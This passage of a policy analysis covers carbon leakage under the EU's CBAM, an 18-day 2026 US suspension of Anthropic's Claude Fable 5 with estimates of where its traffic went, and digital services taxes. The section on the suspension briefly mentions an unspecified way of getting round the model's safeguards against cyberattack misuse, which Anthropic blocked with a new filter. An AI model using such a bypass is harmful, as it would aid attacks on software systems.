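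No import charge addresses leakage through fuel prices. If lower European demand makes coal cheaper, a power station in Vietnam may burn more of it, but its electricity is not sold to the EU, so the charge does not apply to it. If CBAM leads Turkish mills to use less coal, the price falls a little further. *The Global Trade and Environmental Effects of Carbon Border Tariffs* (2026), which models ten world regions, finds that the EU carbon market without CBAM causes significant leakage, partly through higher fuel consumption. Clausing and colleagues take each plant's costs as given, so their results leave out leakage through fuel prices.

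### A border charge compared with wider membership

If more countries price carbon, companies have fewer places to go to avoid the price. In Chen and colleagues' regression, leakage falls by about 4.7 points for each additional 10% of world emissions covered. This implies that a border charge reduces leakage by about as much as covering another 17% of world emissions. The comparison is rough because nearly half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between studies.

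Which countries join matters more than how many. In one model, China's participation cuts leakage through lost competitiveness from 28% to 3%, because much of the production that leaves other countries would otherwise go there. In another model in Chen and colleagues' review, the policy limits leakage through energy prices only if fuel exporters take part. A coal exporter inside the group could hold back supply as demand falls, which the EU can't do with a border charge.

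The larger benefit of wider membership is that the new members cut their own emissions. In the model by Clausing and colleagues, world emissions from steel and aluminium fell by more than 330 million tonnes when China joined Europe's $100 carbon tax, compared with about 18 million when Europe used a border charge and China did not join.

China would lose by joining. Without border charges, joining would cost it $19.69 billion in domestic welfare, before counting any benefit from a more stable climate. With them, the loss would be $18.22 billion, or 7% less, because China's mills would gain less from Europe's higher costs if it stayed out, and its own border charge would protect them from imports if it joined. But China would still pay a little under $60 for each additional tonne cut, so it would find joining worthwhile only if it cared about climate change or wanted something else from Europe.

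### Has CBAM led other countries to price carbon?

Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz, in *The European Union's CBAM*, credit CBAM mainly with speeding up the spread of carbon pricing, which it rewards by deducting carbon prices paid abroad from the charge. They doubt that it will do much to prevent leakage, since they see little evidence of leakage and expect practical problems in applying the charge.

Türkiye is the clearest example of CBAM influencing another country's climate policy. *Between Challenges and Opportunities* (2026), a brief from the Istanbul Policy Center, reports that the EU is the largest export market for Turkish companies and describes Türkiye's 2021 ratification of the Paris Agreement and its first climate legislation as responses to CBAM. *European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism and the Interest-Driven Diffusion* tests that explanation against others by tracing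 the sequence of events, Türkiye's dealings with the EU and its domestic politics. It concludes that CBAM was the main cause, because it changed how the government saw its material interests, although domestic politics also shaped the law.

The evidence that CBAM has influenced policy elsewhere is mostly about timing and stated motives. China announced in March 2025 that it would extend its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, all of which CBAM covers. Brazil has considered carbon pricing partly to reduce its companies' exposure to CBAM. The UK and Norway have planned their own border charges for 2027. Clausing and colleagues note that several governments have named CBAM as a reason for considering or adopting a carbon price.

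But governments also had other reasons. China was running pilot carbon markets years before the EU proposed CBAM, and heavy industry is an obvious next step for any carbon market that starts with power stations. A carbon price also raises revenue and helps a country meet its commitments under the Paris Agreement. The Commission gives other governments technical help with designing these systems, so its advice may have influenced some of them as well as the charge. For most countries, no detailed study has separated these causes. CBAM probably brought some decisions forward, but it is much less certain that those countries would have had no carbon price without it.

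A new carbon price may not cut emissions by much. Neder expects Chinese exporters to receive only very small deductions for the carbon price they pay at home, because China gives out so many free allowances.

### Russia's case at the World Trade Organization

Russia opened a dispute over CBAM at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025. The two sides would normally try to settle in consultations first, but the EU refused to hold them because of Russia's war against Ukraine. In July 2026 the EU also objected to Russia's request for a panel to judge the case. A second request succeeds automatically, as dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026) explains, and the WTO established the panel on September 25, 2026.

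Part of Russia's case concerns the charge itself. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia brings WTO claims against CBAM and other countries express serious concerns*, Russia argues that CBAM takes too little account of what other countries do to cut emissions. It also objects to the default values and to the EU's calculation methods, which it says disregard other countries' monitoring systems and in effect discriminate by origin. WTO members must treat all their trading partners equally and may not treat imports worse than domestic goods. They also may not charge tariffs above agreed limits, so it matters whether CBAM is a tariff or an extension of a domestic carbon price.

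Russia also challenges the free allowances that European producers receive. WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exporting. Russia argues that extra free allowances depend partly on exports, because the trade intensity that helps an industry qualify for them counts exports as well as imports (Garg 2026, *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*).

The connection between free allowances and exports looks weak, because imports also count towards eligibility and a qualifying plant gets the same allowances for a tonne of steel whether the steel is sold inside the EU or abroad. The panel would also have to decide whether free allowances are a subsidy at all. The EU plans to end free allowances in the sectors CBAM covers by 2034 in any case.

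The EU answers that CBAM is an environmental measure that treats all producers even-handedly. In July it told other WTO members that it had designed the charge to comply with WTO rules, according to *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026) reports that the EU has agreed to take part in the proceedings but will deal only with the panel, not directly with Russia.

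Winning the WTO case would probably do little for Russian steelmakers. The EU says it has suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its security, and that Russia can't expect better access to its market while the war continues. The ruling may matter more to other countries. Thailand and 17 other countries and economies have reserved the right to take part as third parties, according to the Thai business daily bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026).

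Even a clear ruling may not settle the dispute. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals, stopped functioning in December 2019, so the loser can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing, unless both sides have accepted another arrangement. The EU supports an interim arbitration system, but it binds only the members that join.

### India, other developing countries and the United States

Brazil, South Africa, India and China have jointly called carbon border taxes discriminatory, S&P Global reports. They object partly because CBAM treats all countries alike. Under the Paris Agreement, rich countries are supposed to carry more of the burden, and each government chooses how to cut emissions. CER considers the charge compatible with WTO law but arguably at odds with the principle that rich countries should do more, since a mill in Mozambique faces the same carbon price as one in Japan.

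Researchers disagree about how heavily the charge falls on poorer countries. CER expects it to cost them more because their heavy industry tends to emit more. Clausing and colleagues' plant data contradict this for steel and aluminium, where producers in poorer countries emit about as much per tonne as those in richer ones. The charge can still hurt individual countries. Indian production is relatively dirty, and adding the border charge costs Indian producers $79 million in the model. Zimbabwe is the most exposed country on a World Bank index because it sends more than 80% of its exports of CBAM goods to the EU.

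Developing countries can also object to who gains. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* finds that the EU benefits mainly by obtaining more imports for each unit of its exports, at its trading partners' expense. CER recommends that the EU spend CBAM revenue on cleaner industry in poorer countries and consider exempting the poorest, at least temporarily.

India and South Africa have threatened WTO complaints of their own. India has also negotiated a free trade agreement with the EU that lowers tariffs in many sectors but leaves CBAM charges in place, according to SteelOrbis' *Indian government to act to mitigate impact of EU's CBAM* (2026). Sandeep Poundrik, the senior official in India's steel ministry, said in February 2026 that exports would remain a problem and promised to help steelmakers keep selling to Europe. India can also keep some of the money that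 would otherwise go to the EU by charging its mills more in its own carbon market, which the EU now recognises.

The United States has no national carbon price, and American critics object instead that CBAM gives credit for carbon prices but not for the costs that other climate policies impose on companies. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU noted American concerns about small businesses and promised to work on more flexibility in how it applies the charge, but it did not promise to exempt American goods. Under the November 2026 rules, an American steelmaker that spends heavily to meet environmental regulations gets no credit for that spending.

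## The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The closest thing to a real test of leakage from an AI suspension lasted 18 days. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models.

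### The order and its withdrawal

The order suspended access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

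The government was concerned about a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic thought the problem too minor to justify a recall. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, but Anthropic still trained a new filter to block the method.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to watch for security problems and fix them, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models.

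The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets linked the reversal to fears that foreign rivals would gain ground. Officials have not confirmed this. If the outlets are right, the prospect of leakage helped end the suspension, much as it helped European cement makers win free allowances.

### Where the traffic went

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies, publishes how much those models are used from week to week, which most companies don't do. *Quantitative Analysis*, an independent blog analysis, grouped OpenRouter's traffic by vendor and counted prompt tokens (the text that users send to a model).

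| Vendor | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
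| Total tokens (trillions) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

The last five vendors are Chinese. GLM is a family of open-weight models from the Beijing company Z.ai. The company released GLM-5.2 in the week after the order, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

Other reports support the broad picture. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the order came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) listed two GLM models in the top ten in September, so GLM's rise outlasted the suspension.

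The exact shares are less reliable. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites CNBC figures that put Chinese models at between 30% and 46% of weekly traffic since February, whereas the table implies about 67%. The shares of the table's eight vendors also add up to almost 100% in the first two weeks, although OpenRouter carries models from many other companies. The analysis seems to have left those companies out, which would inflate every share.

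The figure of zero for GLM is also wrong. In the same analysis's daily data, an older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day before the order.

### A leakage rate of 670%

Between June 9–15 and June 23–29, Anthropic's weekly traffic fell from 5.95 trillion to 5.63 trillion tokens, a loss of 0.32 trillion. GLM's 6.7% of 32 trillion comes to 2.14 trillion. If GLM had started from zero and the order had caused both changes, the leakage rate would be:

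2.14 / 0.32 = 6.7, or about 670%

GLM would then have gained almost seven tokens for each one that Anthropic lost. The leakage rate can exceed 100% if the foreign model uses more tokens per task, but *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000, hardly more than Opus 4.8's 41,000.

The result also changes greatly with the starting point. The table below uses the daily figures for GLM in every row except the first.

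| Assumption | Anthropic's change (trillion tokens a week) | GLM's gain (trillion tokens a week) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM started from zero | −0.32 | 2.14 | 670% |
| GLM started from its actual level | −0.32 | 1.93 | 600% |
| Both would have grown with the market | −0.99 | 1.89 | 190% |
| Compare with June 2–8, before Fable 5's release | +1.05 | 1.87 | None, because Anthropic gained |

The last row shows no loss, since Anthropic's models handled more traffic at the end of June, with Fable 5 switched off, than in the week before its launch. The week of June 9–15 is a poor baseline because it includes both the excitement of the launch and the first days of the suspension.

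The ratio also divides by the fall in Anthropic's total traffic, when it should divide by the fall in use of Fable 5. Suppose Fable 5 had been handling a trillion tokens a week and its users moved 0.7 trillion of them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's total would fall by only 0.3 trillion, and dividing by that would make leakage look more than three times as large as it was. The numerator covers OpenRouter's customers worldwide, but a leakage rate for an American suspension should count only American ones.

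The 670% figure also depends on counting tokens rather than dollars. If Anthropic had charged Fable 5's price for every token it lost, and GLM's hosts had charged a tenth of that price for every token they gained, the dollar figure would be 67%.

### What else happened in June

GLM's daily traffic fits the release of GLM-5.2 better than it fits the order.

| Date | GLM traffic (billion tokens a day) | Event |
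|---|---|---|
| June 2–12 | about 63 | Order arrives on the evening of June 12 |
| June 13–14 (weekend) | 42 and 36 | Fable 5 is off |
| June 15 (Monday) | 50 | Fable 5 is off |
| June 16 | 262 | GLM-5.2 reaches OpenRouter |
| June 17 | 600 | Z.ai releases its weights |
| June 22–30 | about 330 | |

Developers who lost Fable 5 on Friday evening could have moved to GLM-5.1 by Monday, but GLM's traffic that day was below its usual level. It jumped on Tuesday, when the new GLM model appeared. Much of Tuesday's and Wednesday's increase went to the older GLM-5.1, perhaps because coding tools sent requests there automatically. *Quantitative Analysis* could not determine the reason.

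New models often produce such surges. The investor Tunguz had described the pattern on OpenRouter ten days before the order, when open-weight models already handled 69.1% of the traffic that could be classed as open or closed. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, when no suspension was in force. Total use of Kimi models more than quadrupled that month on a similar service run by the cloud company Vercel, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). By comparison, GLM's traffic on OpenRouter had grown about fivefold.

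Chinese models were gaining share well before June. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel's service rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, after DeepSeek released two cheap models. The combined share of the four main open-weight labs, all Chinese, rose from 11% in April to 29% in June and 36% in July. The growth continued after Fable 5 returned.

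GLM's customers may also have come largely from other Chinese vendors. In the OpenRouter table, the five Chinese vendors together had 67.6% of traffic in the week of the order and 65.8% at the end of June. If both weeks are rescaled so that the eight vendors add up to 100%, the Chinese vendors' share instead rises slightly, from 67.7% to 69.1%. OpenAI's traffic grew by about 0.6 trillion tokens a week, almost twice what Anthropic lost, so the totals are just as compatible with Fable 5's users moving to another American company.

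Anthropic's share of tokens in Vercel's data was 32% in both May and June, while total volume grew by 29%, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). A monthly average could hide a small dip in the second half of June, but probably not a large one.

The order may still have helped GLM. Z.ai advertised its model by saying that some frontier models "can suddenly become unavailable", and its shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order. News reports repeatedly mentioned GLM-5.2 and the ban together. Some developers probably tried GLM-5.2 for that reason, but totals by vendor can't show how many.

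### The missing comparison

The carbon studies dealt with the same difficulty by comparing companies that paid the carbon price with similar ones that did not. For Fable 5, a researcher would need to follow individual American customers who used the model between June 9 and June 12 and compare them with similar customers who used only Opus 4.8. Both groups were exposed to the launch of GLM-5.2 and the general growth of the market, but only the Fable 5 users lost access to a model.

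Suppose Fable 5 users and a comparison group each sent 100 million tokens a week to Chinese models before the order. Afterwards, the Fable 5 users sent 150 million and the comparison group sent 140 million. The order's effect would be the difference, 10 million. If the Fable 5 users had been sending 50 million tokens a week to Fable 5, the leakage rate would be 10/50, or 20%. Without the comparison group, the whole increase of 50 million would count as leakage and the rate would be 100%.

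This design also has a weakness, because people who try a new model within three days of its release probably try every new model quickly and might have moved quickly to GLM-5.2 anyway. A researcher could check this against how the same customers reacted to earlier launches. News of the suspension could also have led Opus 4.8 users to look for alternatives, which would make the estimate too low. Other countries can't serve as a comparison group because Anthropic cut off access everywhere at once. OpenRouter and Vercel could track customers over time, but neither has published such a comparison.

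*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) did follow individual developers, although to answer a different question. It used public records from the code-hosting site GitHub, where developers submit code changes as "pull requests", to which Anthropic's coding tool can add the model's name. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

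Among the first group's pull requests that credited Claude, the share naming Fable 5 fell from 82.3% before the order to 0.9% during the suspension, when Opus 4.8 accounted for 74.6%. So those who stayed with Claude mostly went back to the next model down. After Fable 5 returned, only 26.9% of these pull requests named it, while Anthropic was limiting how much subscribers could use it.

Developers also seem to have lost little by switching. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Fable 5 users opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the model's release. They had little reason to look for a foreign replacement if Opus 4.8 could do the same work.

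But Hua's data can't rule out leakage, because a developer who switched to GLM would disappear from the pull requests that credit Claude. The share crediting Claude fell from 16.5% in Fable 5's three days to 6.7% during the suspension, but it had also been 6.7% before the release. That looks more like the end of a burst of experimenting than developers leaving Claude. For the other 93% of pull requests, nobody can tell which AI tool the developer used, if any.

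### How far the episode resembles an AI suspension

June 2026 is a poor guide to how many customers would go abroad if a government suspended a whole class of AI systems. The order removed only two models from one company, so customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 or move to OpenAI. A broader suspension would remove those close substitutes too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This made American alternatives slightly scarcer than usual, but older models from OpenAI and Google remained on sale.

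Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few companies had built anything that depended on it. On Vercel's service, it had reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible, so customers had good reason to wait. They would have more reason to switch to another model if a suspension had no end date.

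The sample probably errs in the other direction, because developers use OpenRouter partly to find cheaper models. Gordon reports that Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens (the text a model produces), while DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that hobbyists and automated developer systems are very sensitive to cost, while companies with critical tasks will pay high prices.

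In July, only 6.1% of businesses that buy AI were customers of services offering open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic's total annualised revenue kept growing, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures cited by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*.

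The episode shows how easily customers could move. Vercel describes switching models on its service as a one-line change, and two popular coding tools added the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on the day it came out. Customers can also use a Chinese model without dealing with a Chinese company. The programmer Willison found nine hosts offering GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter. Many American users of Chinese models choose hosts that keep their data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). A border measure would have nothing to act on when the foreign model is already running on American computers.

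### Did the order push other countries away?

Some observers expected larger effects that would emerge too slowly to show up in a few weeks of traffic. In *Has AI Governance Reached a Turning Point?*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the order left other countries with an unattractive choice between building on American models that they might lose at any time and building on domestic and open-source models, largely Chinese, that are a step behind. He thought many might choose independence even if it meant using worse models.

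Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon that companies and governments would explore models from Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Chinese labs. In South Korea, the founder of the AI company Upstage called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible. Japan instead suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, which would replace one American supplier with another.

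This argument concerns something like investment leakage. A ministry that commissions a national model because of the order may not use it for years and may never return to American suppliers. Development could also move. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China.

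The research firm Gartner replied that the suspension's immediate effect on organisations was limited because the model had been on the market for only three days. *Quantitative Analysis* attributes a similar view to Forrester, a competitor of Gartner. Neither firm dismissed the longer-term risk. Gartner advised companies to think harder about their dependence on foreign suppliers, and Forrester's *Total Recall* warned that access to products described as "generally available" had become conditional.

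The two views can both be right, because one is about work already under way in June and the other is about later decisions. But the evidence for a lasting shift is mainly forecasts made within weeks of the order. South Korea had already launched a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, so not every national AI project since June resulted from the order.

The figures from after Fable 5's return are also hard to interpret. Vercel reports that daily use returned almost exactly to its level before the order, but that nine in ten of the teams using the model in July had not used it before. This might mean that the first users had left for good, or equally that very few teams had had time to try Fable 5 in the three days before it was suspended.

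## Taxes and tariffs on foreign digital services

The EU can charge for the carbon emitted in making imported steel because every shipment passes through customs and an importer in the EU owes the money. A search engine doesn't pass through customs, and most of its users pay nothing. Many governments instead tax the revenue that the companies behind such services earn from local users. Britain and around 30 other countries have introduced these digital services taxes in the last decade, according to TaxWatch's *Under threat* (2025).

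Much of what foreign digital companies earn from a country's users falls outside its corporation tax. International rules generally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if they come from physical activity inside its borders, so a company can sell advertising aimed at British users from an office in Dublin and owe Britain little corporation tax. A digital services tax instead applies to the revenue a company earns from users in the country, wherever the company is based.

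### How the British and French taxes work

Britain has charged its digital services tax since April 2020. According to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), a corporate group is liable if it runs a search engine, a social media platform or an online marketplace, and if these services earn it more than £500 million worldwide and more than £25 million from British users. British groups above the thresholds pay too. A marketplace pays on its fees, not on the value of the goods sold through it, and a retailer that sells its own goods on its own website pays nothing.

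The group then works out how much of its revenue comes from British users. It can rely on information it already has, such as delivery addresses, and it doesn't matter in which country it books the revenue. The first £25 million is exempt, and the rate on the rest is 2%:

tax = 2% × (revenue from British users − £25 million)

Suppose an American marketplace collects £3 billion in fees worldwide, of which £225 million comes from British users. It owes 2% of £200 million, or £4 million. If it keeps a fifth of its British revenue as profit, the tax equals about 9% of that profit. If its margin is 1%, the tax would exceed the profit. Groups with margins below 2.5% can therefore choose a lower rate, equal to 0.8 times their margin, which would reduce the marketplace's bill to £1.6 million.

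France has charged 3% since 2019 (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). It assigns revenue differently, multiplying a group's worldwide revenue from a service by the French share of the service's users. If a social network earns €10 billion worldwide and 4% of its users are in France, the French tax applies to €400 million and comes to €12 million. This is simpler than tracing each sale, but it undercounts French revenue if French users bring in more money than the average user.

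Both taxes depend on figures that the companies supply, but the British tax authority has found no avoidance or fraud. A tax on revenue is harder for companies to manipulate than a tax on profits, because they can't reduce it by inflating their costs. Britain's public spending watchdog advised the authority to prepare for companies with no British presence that might refuse to pay. The authority drew up plans but has not needed them, because every company it identified has paid promptly.

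That record comes from very large companies that want to keep doing business in Britain. It is weak evidence about small foreign providers with no office or bank account there, which the thresholds exempt anyway. The taxes also leave out most AI revenue at present, because they cover search engines, social networks and marketplaces but not the sale of access to AI models.

### What the taxes raise

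Before the British digital services tax began, the government expected it to raise £275 million in 2021–22. It raised almost 40% more, and receipts have grown every year since, reaching £944 million in 2025–26. The 2025–26 figure comes from Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026) and the others from the government's review.

| Financial year | Receipts from the British tax (£ million) |
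|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 380 |
| 2022–23 | 576 |
| 2023–24 | 678 |
| 2024–25 | 808 |
| 2025–26 | 944 |

Only 32 companies paid the UK's digital services tax in 2025–26, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026). Receipts were £944 million, an average of about £30 million per company. The tax rate is 2%, so these receipts imply at least £47 billion of taxed revenue.

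The industry group CCIA (2026) puts France's receipts at $866 million in 2024 and says Britain's £944 million (about $1.3 billion) was nearly 10% more. In dollars the gap would be about 50%, so CCIA has either mislabelled the French figure or compared pounds with dollars.

### Who pays in the end

Several companies passed the taxes on openly. Amazon raised its fees for French sellers by 3% in October 2019 and for British sellers by 2% in September 2020. Google added a 2% surcharge to advertisements shown in Britain from November 2020, and later added 2% in France, where the tax is 3%. Apple left prices in its app store unchanged but reduced what it pays developers in Britain, France and Italy.

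To recover a 2% tax on revenue in full, a company has to raise its price by slightly more than 2%, because the increase is taxed too. Amazon raised its fees by 2%, which recovers almost all of the tax. For example, a £7.50 fee on the sale of a £50 item rose to £7.65. Amazon owes just over 15p of that in tax and keeps almost exactly £7.50. The seller loses 15p, or 0.3% of the item's price, and may absorb this or pass it on to the shopper.

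A company that adds a surcharge to its invoices may still bear the tax itself. Suppose a British company spends £10,000 a month on Google advertising and refuses to spend more. After the surcharge, it buys £9,804 of advertising and pays a £196 surcharge. Google still receives £10,000 but now owes £200 in tax, so it bears the whole tax. Google sells most of its advertising by auction, and if many advertisers keep their budgets fixed, the auction price falls by about as much as the surcharge adds.

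The British government acknowledges that some companies changed their prices in response to the tax, but doesn't estimate how much of the cost they passed on to customers. A difference-in-differences study of advertising prices or sellers' fees could estimate that amount, which can't be worked out from announcements of higher fees.

CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, says that European sellers, app developers and advertisers end up paying digital services taxes. It also objects that the taxes fall hardest on American companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*). Both claims can be partly true, but the more of the tax these companies pass on, the less reason they have to complain about their own burden.

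### The American response

American governments of both parties have treated these taxes as discrimination because most of the companies above the thresholds are American. Their main tool against the taxes is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and respond with tariffs. In January 2021 the government found the British tax unreasonable or discriminatory. That June it announced 25% tariffs on some goods from Britain and five other countries but suspended them immediately. It dropped the tariffs later that year, when the countries agreed to give up their taxes once a global reform took effect.

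The reform would let countries tax part of the largest companies' profits according to where their users are. Governments agreed on an outline in October 2021 but never completed the reform. The participating countries have asked the OECD, which hosts the talks, to plan further work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Britain still describes its own tax as temporary.

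The first payments of Canada's 3% digital services tax, covering revenue back to 2022, were due on June 30, 2025. On June 27 President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and on June 29 Canada withdrew it so that the talks could resume. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States, so Canada had far more to lose from new tariffs than it could gain from the tax.

In 2026 Trump turned to Europe, threatening Britain with a "big tariff" in April (Lacey, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, 2026). In June he threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne. On June 26 he extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). The EU had ratified its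 trade deal with the United States the day before (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026).

A 100% tariff would put at risk Britain's roughly £60 billion a year of goods exports to the United States, more than 60 times what its digital services tax raises. But Trump's legal power to carry out the threat is uncertain. In February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. A lasting tariff over digital taxes would probably need a Section 301 investigation.

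In July, Trump announced such an investigation of the EU over an €890 million fine on Google under EU competition rules for large platforms, not over taxes. In November, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) issued Section 301 findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity.

Britain, France, Italy and Spain have kept their taxes despite the threats, and on November 21, 2026, European Council President António Costa proposed one for the whole EU. Companies would pay 3% of their revenue from online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data, on top of the national taxes. The tax would apply to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide turnover and more than €50 million in digital revenue from the EU. The European Commission expects it to raise about €5.9 billion a year for the EU budget.

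Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026) cites a Politico report that EU leaders were open to a fight with Trump over the tax. On December 4, Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called the sum a small amount for the companies and urged leaders not to back down, according to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網's *#數位稅 新聞*. EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* reports that talks on the law itself are planned for 2027. Member states failed to agree on a similar tax after the Commission proposed one in 2018.

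### Why an ordinary tariff is harder

A tariff is a charge on a product because it comes from abroad. To collect one, customs officers have to know what the product is, what it is worth, where it was made and when it entered the country. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, explains why each of these is hard to determine for a product delivered over the internet.

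Suppose a designer in Jakarta pays an American company $50 for a design program and downloads it from a server in Singapore. Programmers in India wrote most of it, so it might count as American, Indian or Singaporean. Customs officers see only encrypted data, which they can't distinguish from a film or a photograph. If the designer instead pays monthly and uses the program through a web browser, it may never enter Indonesia, and many governments would call it a service, which tariffs don't ordinarily cover.

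A government could instead require the seller to declare its Indonesian sales and pay a percentage of them, but this would hardly be a tariff. Jose notes that a duty on electronic transmissions might in practice become an internal tax on the use of digital services or the revenue from them, much like the taxes Britain and France already have.

Indonesia has come closest to an actual tariff. In 2018 it added a heading to its customs schedule, 99.01, for software and other digital goods sent electronically. The rate is zero, so the heading raises no money, but it allows Indonesia to require import declarations for these goods. Jose knows of no other WTO member with such a heading. In a recent trade arrangement with the United States, Indonesia promised to remove the heading's tariff lines and suspend the declaration requirement.

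### The end of the WTO moratorium

Until March 2026 WTO members also had an agreement, dating from May 1998, to continue not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions. Ministers had to renew this moratorium regularly, usually at conferences about every two years. It was a political commitment, so no member could bring a WTO case against another solely for breaking it. The moratorium covered only duties, while WTO rules on trade in services, which were at issue in the United States' dispute over online gambling, govern whether a country may ban a foreign service.

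Members never agreed on what counted as an electronic transmission. Indonesia justified its tariff heading by arguing that the moratorium covered the signal but not the film or program it carried. A group that included the EU, Japan and Canada held that it also covered the content, since a signal is worth almost nothing by itself. Under this broader reading, the moratorium would presumably have ruled out a customs duty on access to a foreign AI model.

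The moratorium expired on March 30, 2026, when a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended without a deal (World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026)). It had also lapsed after conferences in 1999 and 2003, and members later restored it, but this time they disagreed about the moratorium itself.

USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Türkiye for blocking an extension of the moratorium to the end of 2030. Participants from Africa, South America and Asia told the advocacy organisation Third World Network that American negotiating strategy was largely responsible, because the United States had centred its agenda on a permanent ban. According to Jose, the United States had reduced its demand from a permanent ban to an extension of nearly five years, and India and South Africa had stopped insisting that the moratorium expire.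 Brazil and Türkiye wanted a two-year extension.

Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension of the moratorium, but the WTO's General Council took no decision on the matter in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. The WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) reports that substantive talks had not resumed in any area of negotiation by November 30. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

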